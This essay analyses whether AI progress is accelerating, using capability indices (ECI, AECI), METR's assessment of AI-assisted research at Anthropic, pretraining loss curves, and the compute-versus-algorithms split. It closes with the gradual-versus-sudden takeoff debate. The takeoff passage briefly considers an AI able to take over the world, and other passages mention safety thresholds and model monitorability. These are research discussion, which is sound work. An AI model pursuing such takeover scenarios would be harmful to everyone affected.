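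Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 stood at about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later. Anthropic compared the pace before and after a break in the trend, and the result depended heavily on where it put the break:

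| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The claim that Anthropic made more than eight months' progress in two comes from the ratio of 4.28. But at the earlier pace, 8 points would take only about six months. A line that starts at Opus 4.6 has just one later model to fit, so its slope mostly reflects how far Mythos Preview was above its predecessor and can't show whether the new pace would last.

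Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic fitted a line rising 13.6 points a year to eight models, ending with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error.

Opus 4.7 is a rough comparison for Mythos Preview, since it came from the same developer in the same month but belonged to a lower tier. Its ordinary score suggests that whatever raised Mythos Preview's score had not improved everything Anthropic was building. The score is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because Mythos Preview had little time to help with Opus 4.7.

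METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a wide interval, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as Epoch AI once found for the ECI, an 8-point gain should have tripled the horizon to about 36 hours. An estimate of "at least 16" is compatible with that, but also with a much smaller increase.

### Claude Fable 5.2

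Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, 5 points above the previous record, which GPT-6 Astra had set two months earlier. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 150.1 when GPT-5 came out and rises by 14 points a year. Extending it gives a rough idea of how far ahead the latest models were:

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 | 0 |
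| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | 169 | 165 | about 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 168 | about 5 |

Epoch AI fitted this line to scores from before its November switch to a Bayesian method. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. One point equals nearly a month of progress at this pace, and the slope of 14 is rounded, so Fable 5.2 could have been four to seven months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but caution that Fable 5.2's score is "just one data point".

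### Other reasons for a high score

A developer can beat the trend by building a bigger or costlier model with the same methods. Mythos Preview belongs to a tier above Opus and is reportedly larger, so its score may reflect a one-time gain from greater size. However, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). His statement allows for exceptions, and a model of a new size would be an obvious candidate.

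The delay between building a model and releasing it also affects how far above the trend it appears. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. At 14 points a year, the trend rises nearly 2 points in seven weeks. If a developer that usually waits five months releases one model immediately, that model will look five months ahead even though research has not sped up. This may apply to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic announced its scores without releasing it to the public. Skipping releases makes the next model look like a leap over the last record, but doesn't put it any further above a trend line based on dates.

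The tests can also favour a new model. As older benchmarks saturate, a leading model's position depends more on the few tests that still separate it from its rivals, and a developer's internal benchmarks may resemble the tasks it trains its models on. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

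Noise in the scores probably explains less of Fable 5.2's lead. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although only 3 or 4 points separate them. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over Astra is therefore unlikely to be measurement error, if Fable 5.2 has taken a similar number of informative tests.

People notice a model because it is above the trend line. About one record in 20 should land above the 90% range around Epoch AI's trend line by chance. If the records are independent, the probability that at least one of 15 does so is about 54%. One such record in a series of this length is therefore to be expected, even if the trend has not changed.

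### What later releases can show

Later models can separate the explanations, because each predicts a different future for the record. Here are the predictions for the ECI after Fable 5.2's score of 174, assuming that a change of slope would double the old pace to 28 points a year:

| Explanation | February 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or an early release | 174 | 175 | 182 |
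| Level jump | 178 | 181 | 188 |
| Change of slope | 181 | 188 | 202 |

If Fable 5.2 was lucky or early, the record score should stall until the old trend line catches up in spring 2027. If it marked a one-time jump, the record should stay about 6 points above that line. If it marked a change in slope, the gap should keep widening. The February predictions are only 3 or 4 points apart, which is close to the uncertainty in a single score, so it will probably take about six months to tell a jump from a lasting acceleration.

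Releases up to December 2026 are already evidence against chance alone as the explanation for scores above the trend, because two developers would have had to be lucky at about the same time. Astra was above the trend line before Fable 5.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed Fable 5.2, is now one of the top two models on the ECI.

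The scores so far don't distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace of progress. The models in the table above were 0, 4 and 6 points above the trend line. A doubling of the pace in June would have produced gaps of about 0, 3 and 6 points, and a one-off jump in September could have produced gaps of 0, 5 and 5. Both patterns match the observed gaps to well within the uncertainty.

The eight months of releases since Mythos Preview rule out a sustained pace 4.28 times as fast as the old trend. Between June and November, the ECI record rose by 12 points, compared with 6 expected under the old trend and 25 at the faster pace. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from the results, but found them consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement".

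Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through a year would by itself make that year's pace look 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, depending on how an analyst fits the line. One such jump could therefore explain much of the 1.7 estimate and less of the 1.9 estimate.

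However, if a chart uses release dates for older models but completion dates for the newest, unreleased ones, the newest appear too early. A seven-week delay between completion and release adds about 2 points to their apparent lead over the trend, which is too little to explain a doubling over a year but enough to matter for a small bend. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has since disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November, the last of which scores well above Fable 5.2. We would expect this if the slope had changed, but one more high score can't rule out a second jump.

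### Whether AI research is bending the curve

If the acceleration lasted, an obvious possible cause would be that Anthropic's researchers increasingly use AI to build the next AI. METR's assessment of the company is the most detailed outside evidence about this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

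The 1.9-fold rise on the AECI has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its recent acceleration comes only from later scores being more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make other developers' scores a poorer guide to the change in pace. The public ECI gives a similar figure for the whole industry. The record rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 a year, which is 1.4 times the trend. That comparison ends on an unusually high score, so it probably overstates the recent pace.

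METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

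Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If algorithms supply a share f of that growth, doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires algorithmic progress to run at

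1 + 1/f

times its old pace. That is 3 times if f is a half and 2.5 times if f is two-thirds. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the necessary speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Since new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra settles on roughly 10 times, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

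The calculation shows that the reported numbers could be consistent, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the acceleration. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, in which case a gain of 12 times would be far too small. Staff estimates are also poor data. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that it provided little evidence about risk.

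AI also appears to help more with some tasks than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of METR's November capability update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, where six models, including the two that lead the ECI, attempted real work tasks and none met the standard expected of an employee.

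This fits METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. AI could still speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction. But an index made mostly of tasks with checkable answers will show gains in coding and running experiments much more readily than gains in choosing a research direction.

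### Rates of progress as safety thresholds

Some developers' safety policies require stronger precautions once AI can automate AI research, and the rate of progress is one way to decide when that has happened. Cotra describes the test in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the faster progress, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

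The second condition matters because the pace can double for other reasons. It more than doubled on the ECI when reasoning models arrived, and few people would attribute that to AI doing the research.

A threshold based on the rate of progress can also give a warning before AI research is fully automated. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report objected that the company had overlooked the danger of substantial acceleration before that point. Such acceleration can happen without full automation. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, even though METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

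*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes a common version of the rate threshold for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An evaluator would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and determine whether a new model breaks it. Mythos Preview shows how much the last two steps can depend on the analyst's choices. Placing the break at Opus 4.5 gave Anthropic a ratio of 1.86, below a threshold of 2, while placing it one model later gave 4.28.

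Anthropic has already had to judge a borderline case. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks that it already has. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution puts about 40% of it above 2, so the AECI alone can't settle the disagreement.

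A developer that mistook a jump for an acceleration would prepare for models that don't arrive. Someone who extrapolated the 4.28-fold pace in June would have expected about twice as much progress by November as occurred. If the developer slowed its work in response, it would delay useful products and lose ground to competitors, and its next warning might be less credible. Anterola and colleagues point out that one company's precautions are less effective when others don't adopt them, which makes it more tempting to read a borderline figure as below the threshold.

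Missing a real acceleration would leave less time to prepare. If the pace doubles and a developer waits six months to be sure, its models gain 14 points instead of 7, so safety work planned for a full year has to be ready in six months. The developer may also be using the stronger models internally well before outsiders can test them.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the threshold triggers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Closer monitoring and outside access disrupt little, so one or two models above the trend can justify them, but a long pause in development would need stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier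 labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and how the company divides its compute. With regular figures, outsiders could look for a change in the inputs to research without waiting six months for the scores to confirm it.

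## Scale, training methods and architecture as causes

A developer can raise a model's composite score by spending more compute on pretraining, improving the training data or algorithms, redesigning the network, doing more reinforcement learning, letting the model work longer on each answer, or adding inputs and tools. Benchmark scores alone can't tell these causes apart. Better evidence arrived in November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models. Loss responds to some of these changes but not to others:

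| Change | Effect on pretraining loss | Effect on a composite score |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining compute | Falls | Rises on most tests |
| Better pretraining data or algorithms | Falls without extra compute | Rises on most tests |
| New architecture | Falls if the new design predicts text better | Rises on most tests, or only on some, such as those with long documents |
| More reinforcement learning | None | Rises most where software can check the answers |
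| More computation per answer | None | Rises most on problems with many steps |
| Added inputs or tools | Little or none | Rises on tests that need them |

### What the loss figures measure

Loss describes the base model, which is the network as it stands after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model some text it hasn't seen, notes the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

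loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

If a model gave the three correct tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The formula e^(−L) converts a loss L back to the typical probability of the right token (a geometric mean). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so the typical probability rose from 37% to 40%. At a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, the typical probability is 47%.

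In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for treating loss as a main measure of progress. Pachocki contends that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a good predictor on a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, written-out reasoning doesn't lower loss either.

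Loss is therefore an incomplete measure of ability, but what it misses makes it useful for separating causes. If a score rises while loss stays the same, something other than better prediction probably raised it.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan's article sets the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples:

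| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

(Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels aren't comparable between companies, only the slopes.)

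o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher, although their base models predict code almost equally well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, puts much of o3's gain down to reinforcement learning. Losses this close suggest that OpenAI started from the same base model, or nearly the same one. In that case the comparison also holds the architecture, the pretraining data and the pretraining compute fixed. But equal loss doesn't prove it, because two quite different networks can reach the same loss, as the experiments of Du and colleagues showed.

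Several other things did change between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI used far more reinforcement learning, let the model reason at length before answering, and had eleven more months to collect training data and refine its methods. The 22-point difference is the combined effect of these changes. Separating the effect of training from that of reasoning time would require testing o3 at different lengths of reasoning.

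The Claude models provide limited evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first of the three with an extended reasoning mode, and it gained 7 points. The previous gain of 3 points came without such a mode, so ordinary work after pretraining can also raise the index. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are still the best example of a pair with a known common base. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and R1 scored 6.6 ECI points higher. The gain from further training therefore differs a good deal between developers, and OpenAI's was unusually large.

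GPT-4.5, by contrast, had the lowest loss in the table. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3. Better pretraining therefore raised the score, but by at most 10 points, because GPT-4.5 probably also benefited from newer methods after pretraining. OpenAI's approach with o3 raised the score more.

If the two gains were additive, a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's later training would have scored about 159, well above GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't build one in time because later training is harder to scale on a large, new model. It takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon. Epoch AI believes OpenAI scaled up the later training on a smaller model instead. As a result, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet its ECI was 12 points higher.

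On Epoch AI's own index, which gives slightly different scores, the record rose by 23.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss, accounts for 18.3 of those points, or about three-quarters of the rise.

This is compatible with the trend lines, which estimate that more than half of the rise would have happened at the pace before reasoning models. The losses indicate which stage of training produced the gain, and a different stage might have produced part of it if reasoning models had not been developed. Without them, OpenAI's best model in early 2025 would have been GPT-4.5, about 11 points above GPT-4. Reasoning models had passed that level earlier through a different training method, and they then improved further.

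### How far to trust the loss curve

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes OpenAI's curve to mean that the base model behind GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4's, despite nearly three years between them. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

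He also mentions that the flat part of the curve may be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. A tokenizer that splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens would raise a loss of 0.91 to 0.96 with no change in the model's skill, because each token would carry more information. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o's base model could be much better than GPT-4's, even though their losses look nearly equal.

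The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is safer. OpenAI says in its description of its open-weight model gpt-oss that GPT-4o and o4-mini use the newer tokenizer, so o1 and o3 very probably used it too.

Loss is also easy to distort. Kaplan warns that a developer can change it by altering the training set-or the format of the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect. OpenAI's test set is small and consists of code, and developers have trained their recent models more heavily on code. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that this could exaggerate recent improvements.

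Ivanov's own study answers part of this objection, at least for open-weight models. It covers 19 such reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on code newer than its training data and fitted a formula that predicts the ECI from loss and release date. Using web pages or other text instead of code made little difference to the result.

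At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress would have happened without better base models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The 52% excludes the initial gain from learning to reason, because all the models in the study were already reasoning models.

That share is lower than the near-total share at OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3, probably because open-weight developers were improving their pretraining at the same time. It includes every improvement over time other than lower loss, so it covers longer reasoning and training aimed at particular benchmarks as well as reinforcement learning.

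The split is useful for assessing Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov estimates that such a limit would at most halve the pace of progress, if the result holds for the leading closed models. According to oaoage, Kaplan is concerned that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

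### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

Pretraining contributed much more to progress in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the losses of the 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the older rate, but takes about one at the newer rate.

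The composite scores accelerated far less than sevenfold. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the ECI record rose only about 1.4 times as fast as its trend. If pretraining loss were the main driver of the index, the slopes of the two curves should have changed together.

METR's suggested explanation for the mismatch between loss and benchmark scores, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A new base model might be much better at answering immediately but gain less from a long chain of reasoning than its predecessor did. Most benchmarks let models reason, so the score would rise less than the loss suggests. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

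The fall in loss itself may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity it already had, in several successively larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, the steep slope mostly reflects a backlog and should flatten once the backlog is cleared. gw presents this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

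Anthropic's results differ in that loss and score improved together. According to 机器之心, the company's unreleased model from November had a much lower loss and a much higher index score than earlier models. Reinforcement learning can't lower a base model's loss, so better pretraining must have contributed to at least the lower loss.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up appears only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores followed their earlier trend until late 2025, then began to rise about twice as fast. The two companies each sped up once, by about the same factor, a year or more apart. Large-scale reinforcement learning would explain this pattern if Anthropic adopted it later.

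OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, which is useful evidence. Anthropic is a rough comparison for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 because it faced the same benchmarks and had much the same supply of chips. Its steady pace that year makes it less likely that a change in the tests alone caused the break in OpenAI's trend. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's own later speed-up is weaker. Anthropic's data are sparse, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained from extended reasoning months earlier, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's help with research. The drop in loss also shows that something else was improving by November 2026.

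### A new method as a new way to spend compute

In the evidence up to 2025, adding reinforcement learning raised scores more than a larger pretraining run did. The gain may reflect scale as well as method, since reinforcement learning also takes compute. A model has to attempt the same problems many times, often at length, before the algorithm can reward the better attempts.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives an S-curve that relates this compute to results. The table below applies the curve to an invented model whose pretraining used 100 units of compute. The model's pass rate starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80%, and is halfway between the two after 10 units of reinforcement learning. The curve's steepness, B, is set to 1.

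| Compute for reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 25% |
| 10 | 110 | 50% |
| 100 | 200 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 79% |

From the first row to the second, the pass rate doubles and total training compute rises by only 9%, but the developer increased one kind of compute tenfold. The method made it worthwhile to use more of that kind, which hardly anyone had used much before. On a chart of scores against total training compute, the gain would look like an almost vertical jump that owed nothing to scale.

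Scaling up reinforcement learning stops being a small addition to total compute once it uses about as much as pretraining. Going from 10 units to 100 again adds 25 points, but it nearly doubles the total compute. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's whole compute budget, and in this example the model is close to its ceiling anyway. A new method can therefore cause a burst of rapid progress even if it never becomes more efficient. For the faster pace to last, researchers have to raise the ceiling, reach it with less compute, or find yet another way to use compute.

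Computation per answer works in a similar way, except that the cost comes when people use the model. In the simplest case, a model makes k separate attempts at a problem, each with a probability p of success, and a reliable checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. The chance of success is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 20%, the chance of at least one success is 59% with four independent attempts and 97% with sixteen. A fixed model can go from a poor score to a nearly perfect one if it is given sixteen times as much compute per problem. Reasoning models usually write one long answer instead of sixteen short ones, but within it they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

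The formula also shows why the method suits mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked reliably. Without such a check, the model may produce the right answer among the sixteen and still submit a wrong one. Reinforcement learning probably helps by both raising p and teaching the model to check itself. A model without this training would make poor use of extra reasoning time, so it is hard to attribute a gain to either one alone.

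Tools and other software can raise scores without any change to the model. In the clearest case so far, two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. An index that tests old models with old software and new models with new software will count part of the software's effect as progress in the models.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. The main evidence is how little compute Anthropic says it used. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic has confirmed this figure includes training after the base model. This matters because the figure would mean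 little if it left out reinforcement learning.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish similarly thinks compute tracks the advance of the best models less closely than outsiders expected, and that many recent gains came from algorithms. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical of the industry.

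Ho and colleagues estimated the size of the effect from public data. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the requirement would fall about 74-fold.

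To compare this with growth in compute, researchers multiply the two into "effective compute". If efficiency improves by a factor a each year and training compute grows by a factor c, the share of progress that comes from efficiency is

ln a / (ln a + ln c)

When *a* = 6, algorithms' share is 72% if compute doubles every year, 56% if it quadruples and 44% if it grows tenfold. Algorithms therefore dominate, in Kaplan's sense, whenever training compute grows less than sixfold a year.

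"Algorithms" is a broad term in this calculation, though. Ho and colleagues compared capability with training compute and attributed to software any improvement that training compute didn't explain. That remainder includes better data and longer reasoning, which uses compute after training. Some of the sixfold gain may come from compute that developers moved from training to use. The estimate also depends on the distances between composite scores, which are less reliable than their order.

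A controlled experiment gives a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the gain in pretraining came from data and how much from the models. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

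Together, the two factors give a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, compared with sixfold a year in Ho and colleagues. The experiment left out reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and companies' secret methods. It also stopped at 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Anthropic mentions. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text too.

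Some methods help little at small scale but a great deal at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. The design would look nearly worthless in a test with small models.

This makes the division between scale and methods partly arbitrary. In Davidson's example, a developer who adopts the design and moves from the small run to the large one increases effective compute 400,000-fold. If the design comes first, it accounts for a factor of 1.1 and scale for a factor of about 364,000. If the larger run comes first, scale accounts for 100,000 and the design for 4, though the final model is the same. An estimate of the percentage of progress due to algorithms therefore needs to specify the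 scale at which their effect was measured.

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. The limit of 10^26 operations applies to training a single model, not to all the experiments that came before it.

### Whether a new architecture caused the jump

OpenAI hasn't published the full designs of GPT-4 or GPT-5, so outsiders can't train the two on the same data with the same compute and compare the results. But models that share a base provide strong indirect evidence about the effect of architecture. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as V3, so a new architecture can't explain its 6.6-point lead over V3. If o1 and o3 used GPT-4o's base model, as their losses suggest, a new architecture can't explain most of the rise in OpenAI's scores up to April 2025 either.

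Like GPT-4, the leading language models are still transformers that learn by predicting the next token, but developers have made many changes within that design. One of the best known is mixture-of-experts, which divides part of the network into many sections and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets a model hold far more weights without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each token.

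Longer context windows depend on similar savings. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, stored as "keys" and "values". OpenAI reports that in gpt-oss, 64 attention heads (the parts that look things up in this record) share 8 sets of keys and values, so the record takes up an eighth of the memory that separate sets would need. This saving, together with a method for extending the range of text positions the model can process, lets gpt-oss handle 131,072 tokens at once.

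Such changes may affect a composite score very unevenly. A longer context adds points on tests with long documents but may add none on short mathematics problems. Support for images and sound accounted for up to 12 of GPT-5's 30 extra points on the AGI Score, but would not show up in a loss measured on code. Adding such support doesn't require a new architecture, since a developer can connect a separate speech recogniser to an existing model.

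Patel and Han's experiment comes closest to a controlled test of design. The 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes works out at about 1.24-fold a year. Architecture accounts for only part of that gain, because the recipes also differed in optimisers, learning rates and other settings. These results suggest that design has contributed slow, steady gains at small scale.

Patel and Han think this understates its importance. In their view, the main contribution of model research was to make more compute usable. As networks and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and runs become too slow to finish. Mixture-of-experts, more efficient forms of attention and more stable network designs each removed or loosened one of these limits. If so, the gains from scale would depend on architecture, but changes in architecture would rarely appear as separate jumps in scores.

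The balance among these causes may have shifted since GPT-5. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times. Establishing how much of Astra's score comes from the loops would require comparing it with an ordinary transformer that had the same training data, compute and reinforcement learning.

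## The dispute over gradual and sudden progress

Well before GPT-5, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether very powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems "takeoff". Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky of a sudden one. When the two debated the question in September 2021, they disagreed partly about whether a smooth curve is reassuring.

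### Christiano: a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful one, so someone will build it first. That version would transform the economy, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. Christiano counts progress as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

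Christiano expects few large jumps mainly because AI developers compete. He argues that if an AI that could take over the world were worth building, a weaker one would have earned someone enormous profits six months earlier. Intense competition uses up the easy improvements, leaving little room for anyone to leap ahead. Large jumps are more likely where few people have tried, as in computer Go before the AI company DeepMind took it up. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's programs ended up about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of roughly 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he put the jump at about ten years.

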